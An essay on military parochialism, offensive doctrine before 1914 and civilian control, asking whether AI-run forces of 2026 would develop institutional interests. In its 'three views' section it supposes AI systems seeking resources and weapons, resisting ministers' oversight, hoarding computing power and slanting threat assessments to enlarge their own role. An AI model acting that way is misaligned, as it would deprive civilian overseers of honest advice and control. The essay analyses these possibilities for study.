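# Would AI-run militaries develop institutional interests of their own? Offensive doctrine, parochialism and civilian control

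## What military parochialism means and what an AI-run force would be

Military parochialism is the habit, within an armed force, of judging policy by its effect on the force's own size, independence, budget, prestige or routines. Political scientists and historians study it because they suspect it leads to war plans that don't serve the country's needs. For example, an army that would grow under a plan to attack may come to believe that attack works and advise its government accordingly. Most explanations start with officers, who want to advance their careers and see their services prosper. If officers' interests distort war plans, what happens when machines with no promotions, pensions or regiments to protect do the planning?

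Some advocates expect AI to improve military planning, and an essay from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that AI planning tools could reduce groupthink, favour-chasing and harmful biases. Nobody can check this forecast against a real case, because AI runs no military. The evidence consists of a long record of human militaries, a few years of tests on AI models, and inference from one to the other.

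### Doctrine and civilian control

A military's doctrine is its settled ideas about which means to use and how to fight. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen sorts doctrines by what they are meant to do to an adversary. A military with an offensive doctrine aims to disarm the adversary by destroying its forces. One with a defensive doctrine aims to deny the adversary what it wants, and one with a deterrent doctrine aims to punish the adversary enough to make aggression not worthwhile. A country that fears invasion could plan to march across the border and break the enemy's army, to hold the border, or to threaten the enemy's cities. Posen also treats the weapons a military owns as evidence of its doctrine, since militaries tend to acquire forces that suit how they mean to fight.

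But an offensive doctrine is not necessarily parochial. A small country with no room to retreat, as Israel was before 1967, has a reason to fight on enemy soil that is unrelated to its generals' budgets. Calling a doctrine parochial is a claim about why a military holds it, and that is much harder to establish than what the doctrine is.

Britain between the world wars shows how hard it is to tell parochialism from sincere belief. The Royal Air Force argued that bombers would decide the next war by striking the enemy's homeland, which was also the best argument for funding a large air force separate from the army and navy. The Admiralty wanted a battle fleet that could sail to Singapore and face Japan. For much of the 1930s, the army's leaders wanted a field force to fight on the Continent. Each service recommended the war in which it would have the most money and autonomy. This fits parochialism,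 but someone who has spent his life around aircraft may also sincerely think that aircraft win wars. Carter, a US Air Force major who compared the British, Israeli and American air forces, observes that the idea of airpower as inherently offensive recurs throughout its history.

Civilian control is the ability of political leaders to decide military policy and have it carried out. British ministers exercised it in the late 1930s when they moved money towards fighters, which the Air Staff had ranked below bombers. A minister has little control if the services quietly ignore the policy he signs, or if he can choose only among plans they have written for him.

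### Liking war, liking attack, liking money

Arguments about militarism often run together three claims: that militaries like war, that they like offensive doctrine, and that they like resources and independence.

In *Militarism*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera (2001) argues that militaries make war more likely as an unwanted side effect of protecting their organizations, because the doctrines and forces that serve this purpose are dangerous. He rejects the older argument that militaries live by war, so they prefer it and start it. His account better fits how officers behave, since they do much of the dying and a large war can wreck the army they have spent decades building.

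The claim about resources and independence is the most modest, and it applies well beyond the military. According to Van Evera's lecture notes, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, organizations in general want size and wealth, freedom from outside direction, as little uncertainty as possible, and the preservation of their "essence", the activity they regard as their real work (flying, for an air force). Concluding that militaries favor attack requires a further argument, that offensive doctrines serve these wants better than defensive ones do. The standard example cited for it is the "cult of the offensive", the belief in the attacker's advantage that was widespread in Europe before 1914.

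With AI, any one of the three claims can be true without the others. A model might favour attack because it learned from military writing that does, yet do nothing to protect a budget. Another might resist oversight or hoard computing power without favouring attack. Escalation in a simulated crisis, meaning a move to a more violent level of conflict, is a separate behaviour, since a force with a purely defensive doctrine can escalate too. Evidence of one of these behaviours is therefore weak evidence of the others.

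Van Evera concedes in his notes that one version of his theory, in which militaries spread self-serving ideas that lead civilians into war, does not fit many militaries, perhaps most. Using the German army of 1914 as the human baseline would therefore make AI-run forces look better than they should.

### Language models and agents

Most of the systems at issue are built on language models. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across a huge amount of writing, adjusting the weights slightly after each error. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on scores that reward some outputs over others. Developers can influence a model's inclinations this way, but they do not write them directly, so they have to test the model to find out what it will recommend.

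An AI agent is a model equipped to take actions. An August 2026 opinion article in War on the Rocks lists the usual parts as tools, memory and planning loops. While a chatbot returns text to its user, an agent can run a search every morning, send emails or change a network setting, then examine the result and choose its next step.

### Degrees of AI-run force

AI can enter a military as an adviser, as staff or as an executor, and the openings for parochialism differ in each role.

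An AI adviser answers questions. In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Risa Brooks expects senior officers to consult AI systems as "strategic counselors" when they weigh military options. The officer still decides what to ask and which answers to pass on to the minister. An officer who wants to protect a programme can leave out advice that counts against it, so the old parochialism would survive almost unchanged at this level.

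Staff work is the preparation that fills most of a headquarters' day. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has examined two staff tasks that might be automated, resupplying army artillery and rocket units with ammunition and scheduling daily air sorties. Deliberate planning for those sorties has followed a 72-hour timeline for decades. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that during the war with Iran, technologists sat beside operators at US Transportation Command and prototyped dozens of apps, some of them AI bots. Even routine staff work carries influence, because whoever drafts a commander's options has settled much of the decision before the commander chooses.

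An executor carries out orders. Brooks imagines the commander of a carrier group telling a system simply to "protect the carrier", which would bypass the junior commanders who coordinate the defence today. A machine's task can also be very narrow. For decades, warships have carried guns that do no planning but can fire on incoming missiles without a human command for each shot.

In an AI-run force, AI systems would do most of the planning, assessment and execution, under human political authority. This definition excludes scenarios in which machines overthrow a government. A president or cabinet still decides on war and peace, and the difficulty is whether the force gives honest advice and follows orders. The word "most" makes the boundary vague. If officers only glance at the hundreds of machine-drafted plans they approve each day, humans formally run the headquarters, but it is not obvious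 whether it is AI-run in practice. AI systems could also take on these roles in any order, and to different degrees in different units. A cyber unit could hand over nearly everything while an infantry unit hands over only its paperwork.

### Where things stood in late 2026

No force was AI-run in late 2026. Most of the public detail concerns the United States, and most of it comes from officials describing their own programmes.

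The broadest programme is GenAI.mil, a portal that has given US defence personnel access to commercial AI models since December 2025. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal, and the Pentagon announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. On 22 September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). About half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day. Officials put the number of users before the portal launched at roughly 80,000.

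The official figures are inconsistent. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). The same month, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, counted 1.6 million people who had ever used the portal. The 24 September claim in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) is hard to reconcile with the 1.7 million Mazol gave two days earlier. Mazol's figure of half a million is probably the most useful, since it separates people who rely on the tools from people who have only tried them. Much of that use is office work. Personnel have also built agents on the portal, 100,000 by April and "hundreds of thousands" by late June according to the department, but these totals reveal little about what the agents do.

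Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks networks for the US Army, has gone further. In April 2026 its Task Force Lexington began building agents for a few jobs, including data engineering. MeriTalk (2026) reported that by 12 October the command was planning an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, a counterpart to the human teams that defend military networks. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said all the work still had a human in the loop. According to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026), every agent has the same work role as a human, and every machine team checks in daily with a human team. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may start doing unsupervised.

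Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. The speed and the human supervision are both his own claims, and he said the command plans to let agents do more on their own as they prove reliable. The command has also sought an offensive agent that would need "minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), although no working version is publicly known. Separately, the Army was about to pay two companies for agents that respond to intruders on its networks within limits set by a human operator.

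AI staff work comes closest to the use of force in targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system's computer-vision models draw a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone video. A user can select one, see which strike assets are nearby and compare them by measures such as time to strike. In a newer programme, Agent Network, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's press release of June 2026, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the system does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. That may well be accurate, but the agents would still determine which developments reach commanders as options. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to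 give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports that a defence intelligence security official outside the programme expected it to be nearly impossible to govern all the agents now spreading through the department.

By the degrees above, GenAI.mil is mainly an adviser, while Maven, Agent Network and the cyber teams do staff work, and the cyber teams have also begun some execution. The institutions are starting to change too. A national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons so that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". By December, officials had deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

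### Three views of an AI-run force

On one view, AI-run forces would acquire the drives that human militaries have. The main argument for this view is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A system charged with defending a country can do so better with more sensors, more weapons and fewer interruptions from ministers, so it might seek these things even without an officer's career interests.

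A rival view is that parochialism arises only when people have careers to protect. Officers defend their service because their promotion, standing and friendships depend on it, and a model that nobody can promote or retire has no such stake. On this view, a force run by such models would make mistakes, but they would not tend to favour the force itself.

The remaining view is that the interests belong to the people and firms around the machines, including the command that sets a system's goals, the service that pays for it, and the company that trains it and wants to sell the next version. Brooks anticipates part of this when she warns that civilian leaders may come to suspect officers of using the technology as an excuse to advance a strategy they already preferred.

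Errors in threat assessment could distinguish these views. An AI system might, for example, overstate the strength of a neighbouring army. If AI systems acquire institutional drives, the error should grow whenever a lower estimate would shrink the system's own role, even if no human pushes for this. If parochialism requires a career, the system's errors should not consistently favour its own role. If the interests belong to the surrounding people and firms, the estimates should favour whoever commissioned the system and shift when a different service or vendor takes it over.

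The views also differ on whether models lean towards escalation and attack, and on whether automation would make war plans more rigid or less rigid than the railway timetables of 1914. Another dispute is over proxy metrics, the measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure, as body counts were for progress in Vietnam. A force might pursue the number and lose the war. Two more disputes concern civilian ministers. One is whether they could lose a source of information if every service ran on the same model, since they have often learned from one service what a rival for its budget was hiding. The other is whether they could question an AI system about its doctrine as they can a general, since that doctrine may lie in billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

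## The view that militaries favour attack out of institutional interest

In August 1914 Germany, France and Russia each opened the First World War with a large offensive, and all three failed. The German attack brought Britain into the war, the French one left too few men to stop the Germans coming through Belgium, and the Russian one used up troops that Russia needed against Austria-Hungary. The generals had plenty of warning, because repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire had made ground much easier to hold than to take, and railways let a defender move reserves to wherever the enemy broke in. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that Europeans largely overlooked what four recent wars, from the American Civil War to the Russo-Japanese War, had shown about defensive firepower.

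Van Evera, Barry Posen and Snyder are political scientists who all published on the subject in 1984, and all three suspected that attack can be good for armies even when it is bad for countries. Posen worked out what doctrine would look like if that were true. Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, and in the book *The Ideology of the Offensive*, looked for the origins of the war plans. Van Evera focused more on the effects of the belief in attack once it had spread.

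It is debatable how clear the warning was. An anonymous writer, summarising Snyder's article in 2021, objects that massed infantry attacks did overcome entrenched defenders in the Russo-Japanese War. If so, the generals seem less blind to the evidence, and there is less need to explain their preference for attack by institutional interest.

### From interest to attack

Predictability is probably the most important of the institutional interests that an offensive doctrine is supposed to serve. An attacking army chooses the day, the place and the opening moves, so its staff can plan them in advance and make the enemy react, whereas a defending army has to wait to find out where the attack is coming and then improvise. Van Evera adds in his 2001 chapter on militarism that organizations often prefer tasks that are easier to plan, even when those tasks are harder to perform. Competent officers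 acting in good faith could therefore choose the riskier operation. This part of the argument depends less on ambition than the others do, because a planning staff with nothing to gain from victory, including one made up of machines, might still find an attack easier to plan.

The certainty is partly an illusion, though. Germany could add railway capacity on its own side of the Belgian border but not on the far side, and it couldn't reliably stop a retreating enemy from blowing up the track. Helmuth von Moltke the elder, who directed Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870, rejected the idea that anyone could plan a whole campaign in advance. According to Snyder, the German general staff became intent on planning everything only under Alfred von Schlieffen, its chief from 1891. The same general staff had accepted improvisation under Moltke, which suggests that the desire for certainty varies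 a good deal, even within one institution.

Attack also takes more troops than defence, because an attacker has to overwhelm prepared positions, replace heavier losses and hold what it captures. A general who plans to attack can therefore ask for a larger army. Van Evera cites a 1971 study by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, which found that in every year since the Second World War the US military had requested 25 to 35 per cent more than the president and Congress thought adequate. But most agencies want more money, and the figure does not show that anyone chose an offensive doctrine to get it.

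Snyder gives a closer example from the Soviet Union of the early 1980s. Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of staff, argued that a nuclear war was winnable with acceptable losses and that Moscow should spend more on its forces. Civilian leaders, including the defence minister Dmitriy Ustinov, denied that anyone could win such a war, which implied that a limited budget would be enough. Snyder speculates that the quarrel over doctrine was really about money.

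Militaries also favour attack for its prestige, since capturing an enemy capital earns more of it than holding a border. Snyder argues that in Germany the promise of short, cheap wars won the army public support before it had fought one. He links the aggressiveness of younger staff officers such as Erich Ludendorff and Wilhelm Groener partly to their middle-class origins, because such men relied on the army for their social position.

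Finally, an offensive gives civilians few chances to intervene. A government that plans to hold its border can keep negotiating while its troops wait. Once an attack with a detailed timetable begins, any change a minister requests threatens to wreck the plan, and the generals can truthfully say so. Independence also protects other things officers want. Van Evera points out that outsiders who control an organization's operations learn where they can cut its budget, and can force it to adopt new missions and methods.

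### The need to simplify

An explanation based on interest alone makes the generals of 1914 look more calculating than they probably were. Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* adds another source of bias, the planner's need to simplify. No staff can work through every course that a war among five or six great powers might take, so officers rely on a few rules about what wins wars. The rules have to be simple enough for thousands of people to learn and apply under fire. Schlieffen's remark that "Attack is the best defense" is one such rule.

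Simplification alone could just as easily produce a defensive rule. Institutional interest favours an offensive one, because officers have little reason to question a rule that also justifies a larger and more independent army. Staff colleges then teach the rule, superiors promote the people who have mastered it, and a generation later most officers sincerely believe it. The rule is then an ideology in Snyder's sense, and its believers can reinterpret almost any evidence against it. Schlieffen, for example, saw how well defenders had done in the Russo-Japanese War and concluded that attackers would have to try harder.

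Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, offered a mathematical proof that better guns helped the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000, and every man fires once a minute. The attackers fire 2,000 bullets a minute and the defenders 1,000, which gives the attackers an advantage of 1,000. With guns that fire ten times a minute, the attackers fire 20,000 bullets and the defenders 10,000, so the advantage grows to 10,000.

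Foch's arithmetic is right, but the ratio is still two to one, and he assumes that both sides shoot equally well at equally good targets. In practice the defenders lie in a trench while the attackers run across an open field. If the crossing takes ten minutes and the attackers can't shoot while they run, the defenders fire 10,000 rounds with the old rifle and 100,000 with the new gun. An officer of Foch's ability would probably have noticed this if he had disliked the conclusion.

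Other officers based the argument on morale, which no one could measure. British and French writers held that superior morale could beat superior firepower, and that an army gained that morale by attacking. By this reasoning, a failed attack meant only that the troops lacked spirit.

### What Posen's theory predicts

The theory is hard to refute because it attributes so many motives to militaries. Van Evera holds that an organization forced to choose will protect its "essence" before it seeks growth. That is plausible, but it lets an analyst explain one army's attack by its desire for a bigger budget and another army's refusal to attack by its desire to protect its essence. Posen reduces the problem in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* by first deriving from organization theory what doctrine should look like where soldiers get their way, and then comparing those predictions with real cases.

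He expects such a doctrine to be offensive, for the reasons already given. He also expects it to fit badly with the country's political aims, because officers keep ministers out of planning and ministers know too little to object. As a result, nobody checks whether the army has prepared for a war the government could want to fight. He expects innovation to be slow because a new way of fighting upsets established routines, devalues what senior officers know and brings back the uncertainty that they rely on doctrine to reduce.

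Van Evera's chapter gives examples of slow innovation. Most Western armies resisted giving up horse cavalry for decades after it became obsolete, and in the First World War the Royal Navy opposed the convoy system that eventually saved British shipping. Early in the Cold War, after the United States had built a powerful nuclear force, the Soviet military kept expanding its tank armies, and for years the Soviet Union had no secure nuclear deterrent. Soviet officers passed up a strong argument for more money because the money would have gone to a different kind of force.

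Evidence for one of these predictions shouldn't count as evidence for all of them, because an army may innovate quickly in order to attack, or keep a defensive plan that nobody has matched to foreign policy. When Posen himself tested the predictions on France, Britain and Germany between the wars, he found the rival balance-of-power theory, which explains doctrine by the dangers a state faces, more useful.

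### France after the Dreyfus affair

The French plan is the easiest of the 1914 plans to trace to institutional interest, because the doctrine changed after politicians threatened the army. For most of the years before 1911, France had planned a moderate counter-offensive. Relations between officers and the republic were uneasy but workable, though many officers were monarchists or Bonapartists. Snyder credits this to civilian managers such as Léon Gambetta and Charles de Freycinet, who persuaded the army to accept three-year military service and in return supported it on money and discipline. Their war plans mixed attack with defence.

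The Dreyfus affair destroyed this arrangement. In 1894 a military court convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, of treason on false evidence, and the army spent years resisting attempts to clear him. Republicans concluded that the army did not answer to the government, while officers thought politicians were meddling in its internal affairs. A new Radical government made Louis André minister of war, and he chose commanders for their politics, limited officers' powers of discipline, cut conscription to two years and wanted war plans to rely more on reservists.

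Doctrine mattered in this quarrel because both sides agreed that short-service conscripts and reservists could defend France, but that only disciplined, long-serving troops could attack. The army therefore had a good answer to André only if it planned to attack. The Young Turks, a group of officers around Colonel Louis de Grandmaison, revived an older case for unrelenting attack by professional soldiers.

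In 1911 the French commander-in-chief, General Victor-Constant Michel, proposed using reservists to hold a line along the Belgian border, roughly where the Germans came through in 1914. Joseph Joffre and other senior officers used Grandmaison's ideas to attack the plan, and Michel lost his post to Joffre. In 1912 Joffre said that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive", and in 1913 he got three-year military service restored.

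The order of events fits the theory well, but it doesn't quite settle the motive. An officer who honestly thought reservists useless would have opposed both the two-year law and Michel's plan without any thought for the army's standing. The episode does show that the argument for attack was useful to the officers who made it when they most needed an argument.

### Germany and the Schlieffen plan

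Snyder traces the German army's doctrine to a lack of effective civilian oversight. No minister was trying to remake the army, and the general staff could plan as it liked.

Schlieffen faced a possible war on two fronts. Russia would need about two months to deploy fully, and he proposed to use that time to destroy France. Most of the German army would sweep through Belgium and northern France in three or four weeks, encircle Paris, and then cross Germany to meet the Russians. By 1897 he had decided that the army had to go through Belgium, because the frontier around Alsace-Lorraine was narrow and easy to defend. He completed the full plan in 1905.

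Schlieffen and his successor, the younger Moltke, both knew the plan's flaws. Supply problems were severe, there were too few troops, the Russians might attack before Paris fell, and invading a neutral country could bring in new enemies. The French could also shift forces by rail to meet the German right wing. Schlieffen's own war games indicated that they could defeat the plan this way, much as Joffre did in 1914. These worries appear in early drafts but not in later ones, although nobody had solved the problems. Snyder's explanation is that German planners had convinced themselves that they needed a rapid victory, and so came to treat one as possible.

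German planners had an alternative. In 1890 the elder Moltke had proposed dividing the army equally between east and west and standing on the defensive, roughly what Germany did in 1915. After Schlieffen's appointment the general staff refused to consider it. In 1912, when Austria-Hungary complained that Germany's war plan gave it no help against Russia, the staff ran a war game in which Germany attacked Russia first. The staff added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French side and reduced the German defenders in the west to an unrealistic number, and the French overran them before the Germans could reach Moscow. Games played around the turn of the century had shown that even a small German force could hold off the French.

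The German staff's rigged war games are harder to explain as honest error than anything in the French case. They are also a reason to be cautious about an organization's tests of its own plans. Even so, the staff could defend its plans on the grounds that the German economy could survive only a short war.

The plan also fits Posen's prediction about political aims. German diplomats hoped to win modest gains by applying pressure in crises, but the army's plan was useless for that because Germany could not mobilize without starting a major war. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow deferred to Schlieffen as soon as he learned of the plan to violate Belgian neutrality, and Gottlieb von Jagow, as foreign secretary, dropped the subject after a memorandum from the younger Moltke. Snyder also holds the civilians responsible, because they passed up chances to take control, partly because they too found a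 quick, decisive war appealing.

### Russia's two offensives

In 1910, when its army was still recovering from defeat by Japan, Russia planned to defend. By about 1912 it planned to attack Germany and Austria-Hungary at the same time. Either attack alone would have made military sense, but Russia did not have the troops for both.

Snyder argues that Russia adopted two plans of attack because it had no civilian authority able to choose between them. Yuri Danilov of the general staff wanted to attack Germany, while Mikhail Alekseev of the Kiev military district wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. Most of the operational commanders agreed with Alekseev, because his offensive ran over flat ground and Danilov's ran over difficult country against strong defences. Both men had powerful friends, and Russia adopted both plans without giving either enough men.

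Institutional interest is a better explanation for this failure to choose than for the wish to attack. Danilov was pessimistic about Russia's military strength and had written the defensive plan of 1910. He came to favour attack because he feared that Germany would defeat France and leave Russia to face Germany alone, which was a reasonable strategic concern. Each man's preference matched his job, since Alekseev was responsible for the Austrian front and Danilov oversaw closer ties with France. But both had held their views before they got those posts, so the posts can't be the whole cause.

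The three cases show that Snyder's theory is more conditional than its reputation suggests. He thinks armies nearly everywhere prefer attack because they work better with offensive plans. But a constant preference can't explain why France and Russia turned to all-out offensives only around 1910 to 1912. For that he relies on relations between soldiers and civilians: distrust in France, deference in Germany, and the lack of anyone to settle disputes in Russia.

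### How belief in easy attack raises the risk of war

Van Evera's 1984 article examines the consequences. He argues that a few extra divisions make little difference where defence is strong but may decide who conquers whom where attack is strong, so governments then watch small changes in the balance with much greater hope and fear. Leaders' belief that attack is strong can lead to war even when it is wrong, as it was in 1914, when they underestimated what machine guns would do to their troops.

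Expansion then looks both easy and necessary. German writers complained that the country's borders were indefensible and proposed wider ones as the solution. Many Germans also expected other states to side with a strong power instead of combining against it. Jagow forecast in February 1914 that Britain would stay neutral, saying "We have not built our fleet in vain," but Britain declared war six months later.

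Leaders who think attack is easy also have a motive for pre-emption, which means moving first to gain the advantage of doing so or to deny it to the enemy. Van Evera argues that this motive grows with how secretly a state can prepare, how far a secret head start would change the ratio of forces, and how much territory that change would win or save. If any of these is zero, there is no reason to hurry. Leaders in July 1914 plainly thought they had reason to hurry. Joffre told the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every day it delayed calling up reservists.

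Snyder is sceptical about pre-emption. He finds that no army expected a two-day lead to win the war, that all of them assembled their troops well back from the frontier, out of reach of a surprise attack, and that they did not race to mobilize when Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum. He makes a partial exception for Russia, which worried about a sudden German blow against France. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because a government may hurry to save twelve miles of its own soil without believing that the war depends on it.

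A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, so it attacks while what Van Evera calls a "window" is open. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, had wondered aloud whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. The stronger attack seems, the more a modest rise in Russian strength seems to threaten invasion.

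Diplomacy suffers as well. Governments are more willing to present rivals with a *fait accompli*, a move already made that rivals must either accept or fight over, because the possible gains are larger. The risks are also larger, because the rival's vital interests are more exposed and it has to respond quickly. Governments also guard information more closely, because an enemy could do more damage with it. They hide their war plans and may hide their demands and grievances to avoid provoking a first strike, so the other side's diplomats have less chance to settle them.

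### Selling force and believing the pitch

Militaries can favour attack for these reasons without wanting war. Tocqueville thought soldiers did want war, because it brings promotions, and Joseph Schumpeter thought professional armies created wars to justify their existence. In his 2001 chapter, Van Evera replies that nobody has shown that militaries gain from war as organizations or think that they do. He quotes a tsarist officer's complaint that war "spoils the armies".

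He also makes what he calls a back-of-the-envelope count of cases. Israeli officers pressed civilians for war before 1956 and 1967, while senior soldiers tried to restrain more warlike civilians in Nazi Germany, in Mussolini's Italy and in Finland in 1939. He concludes that soldiers and civilians are about equally warlike. But his count excludes Germany, Austria-Hungary, Serbia, Russia, Turkey and perhaps France before 1914, and Japan before 1941, because he thinks their officers may have absorbed their own propaganda. Those cases best support Tocqueville and Schumpeter, so his conclusion depends on whether he is justified in excluding them.

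The reason is what Van Evera calls blowback. Officers hear arguments for military spending so often that they come to believe them, and begin to recommend war based on claims first made to win a budget. To win that budget, they have to argue that the country may need force and that force works, and they tend to overstate both points. A government that accepts these arguments also has reasons to use the force it paid for. Before 1914, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz's press office planted thousands of articles in German newspapers, professors toured the country speaking for a bigger fleet, and by 1906 the Navy League had more than a million members.

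Van Evera therefore sees three ways militaries cause wars without intending to: they persuade civilians, they persuade themselves, or they adopt offensive plans and forces that make a crisis harder to get through without war. He thinks persuading civilians did the most harm, and some German officials described the effect. Bethmann Hollweg complained in 1909 that the Pan-Germans, a nationalist pressure group, were making any reasonable foreign policy impossible. Others could still distinguish the propaganda from the facts. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who ran the foreign office, admitted in 1910 that no one else would start a war if Germany did not.

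Blowback is difficult to prove. An officer who has talked himself into war behaves just like one who wanted it from the start, and only a record of his earlier beliefs could distinguish them. If blowback is real, it matters for machines because a belief can persist after the interest that produced it has gone. Officers can inherit arguments that were first made to defend a budget they never needed. A model trained on their writing might inherit those arguments too, although this is an inference and not part of Van Evera's case.

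Van Evera defines militarism as a military filling civilian society with the idea that force is necessary and useful. He counts only two full-blown cases, Germany under Wilhelm II and imperial Japan. He sees milder forms in several countries, including pre-1914 France and Russia and, arguably, the United States early in the Cold War. The theory explains little about wars before industrialization, when professional militaries with interests of their own hardly existed. He defends it by arguing that the two full-blown cases do much to explain the First World War and the Pacific half of the Second.

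He argues that full-blown militarism is rare because it needs several conditions at once. The military has to live apart from civilian society, in a country that is unaware of the danger of militarism and has no strong norm against soldiers in politics. The country also has to be a great power or an isolated one, since the officers of a small state with allies gain little by preaching self-reliance. The Soviet military held militarist views during the Cold War, but the Communist Party forbade it to broadcast them to the public. Israel's military has great influence over what the public thinks about security, but its officers live among civilians and have not used that influence to militarize the country.

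## The views that strategy or culture explains doctrine better

An army may also plan to attack because its country needs it to. In *1914 Revisited*, Sagan (1986) argues that the alliances of 1914 required offensives. Serbia was too weak to face Austria-Hungary alone, and Russia could protect it only by attacking Austria-Hungary. France had to attack Germany to help Russia, and Germany had to be able to attack Russia to help Austria-Hungary. An army that could only defend its own border could not have helped its allies. States that wanted new territory also needed offensives.

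Sagan also thinks the offensives were less foolish than critics claim. He concedes that the French plan was likely to fail, but the German army came close to Paris in September 1914 by a route that avoided the French fortresses. He objects to describing a whole era as favouring defence. Attackers always need some advantage in numbers to win at a particular place, and machine guns increased the advantage they needed without making every position safe.

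In his account, Germany's plan responded to specific opportunities, including Russia's slow mobilization and a Belgian railway junction, Liège, that was open to surprise attack. If the army captured the junction intact, German trains could supply an advance into France. For most of July 1914 nobody knew whether Britain would fight, so German politicians could hope to keep the war on the continent. When Britain's position became clear, the plans left them too little time to pull back.

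Snyder replied in the journal's next issue, in an exchange that covered both the 1914 offensives and the nuclear strategy of the 1980s. His case studies already contained good evidence against Sagan. If Germany attacked for Austria-Hungary's sake, it is odd that the Austrians complained in 1912 that the German plan gave them no help against Russia. The alliance argument works better for Russia, where Danilov wanted to attack Germany because he feared France would fall. France is a mixed case. It had been Russia's ally since the 1890s but kept a moderate counter-offensive plan until 1911, so the alliance alone can't explain the change. A defender of Sagan could answer that a joint attack made little sense until Russia had recovered from its defeat by Japan.

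The argument from alliances is also somewhat circular. France and Russia needed each other's offensives mainly because Germany might attack one of them. If Germany had adopted the elder Moltke's defensive plan, both would have been much safer, although Serbia would still have needed help against Austria-Hungary.

Sagan disputes Snyder's view that a military bias toward offense produced the plans of 1914, but this does not require him to reject the bias itself. Miller (2005), in *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, reports that by 1995 Sagan was himself arguing that militaries prefer offensive doctrines and that pessimistic officers may recommend striking first too often.

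### What German leaders expected

The theory of the cult of the offensive assumes leaders thought attack would be easy. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, uses newer work on German records to argue that Germany's leaders did not believe this. He concludes that they wanted to dominate the continent and provoked the war knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody.

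Lieber takes much of his evidence from the historian Stig Förster, who found that senior German officers expected a huge war of attrition if they failed to win quickly. The decision to leave the Netherlands alone also suggests that planners thought a long war was possible. They wanted a neutral neighbour through which Germany could go on trading, which would have mattered little in a six-week war. *The New History of World War I and What it Means* also challenges Sagan on Britain, arguing that by 1911 or 1912 the Germans were nearly certain Britain would join a continental war.

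If Lieber is right, Van Evera's account of how false optimism leads to war loses its most important example. Snyder's account is weakened less, because an officer who dreads a long war has a strong motive to convince himself that a quick victory is possible. Institutional interest still plays some role in Lieber's version, because the general staff hid many of its plans from civilians. But those civilians also believed that war was inevitable and that 1914 was the best time for it, so the army had little need to persuade them. *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008) continued the dispute. Defensive realism is the theory that states mostly seek security and can end up at war through fear of each other, and 1914 has long been its main example.

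Terence Zuber, a military historian and former American army officer, went further in 1999 and denied that the Schlieffen plan was ever a war plan. He argues that Schlieffen wrote the 1905 document to show the government that the army was too small. It used units that didn't exist, some of which still didn't in 1914. Schlieffen kept it with his personal papers, which passed to his daughters, and it did not reach the military archive until 1931. According to Zuber, the army meant to let the French attack first and then counter-attack, and officers invented the story of a perfect plan after the war to blame its failure on dead colleagues.

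Zuber's critics reply that the document reflected aims that also appear in other German plans. The war games are disputed too: Snyder relies on games in which the French defeated the plan, while Zuber says that nobody ever played it. Zuber's version would weaken one part of the interest theory, because Germany would no longer be a clear case of an army committed to all-out attack. It would support another part, because the German chief of staff would have used an imaginary offensive to ask for a bigger budget.

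### Posen and the threatened minister

Posen argues that when ministers think their country is safe, they attend to other things and leave doctrine to the soldiers, who shape it to suit themselves. As a threat grows, ministers start asking what the army or air force would do in a war, and they force a change if they don't like the answer. Institutional interest should therefore matter most when a country faces little threat.

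His best-known example is RAF Fighter Command, the part of the British air force that defended the country against bombers. The Air Staff believed that the main defence against bombers was more bombers. As Germany rearmed, ministers feared a sudden attack on London and worried about the cost of matching the German air force. In late 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, argued that the RAF's first task was to keep Germany from winning quickly, and that fighters could do this more cheaply. The cabinet largely agreed. By 1940 Britain had enough modern fighters, directed by radar, to defeat the German air offensive.

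Ministers had help from Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command and had worked on air defence for years, and from the engineers whose work on radar had only recently made it practical. Before radar, the RAF couldn't have provided an effective fighter defence even if a minister had demanded one. The case shows that civilians can overrule a service's preference when they are worried enough, provided that someone inside the service has an alternative ready.

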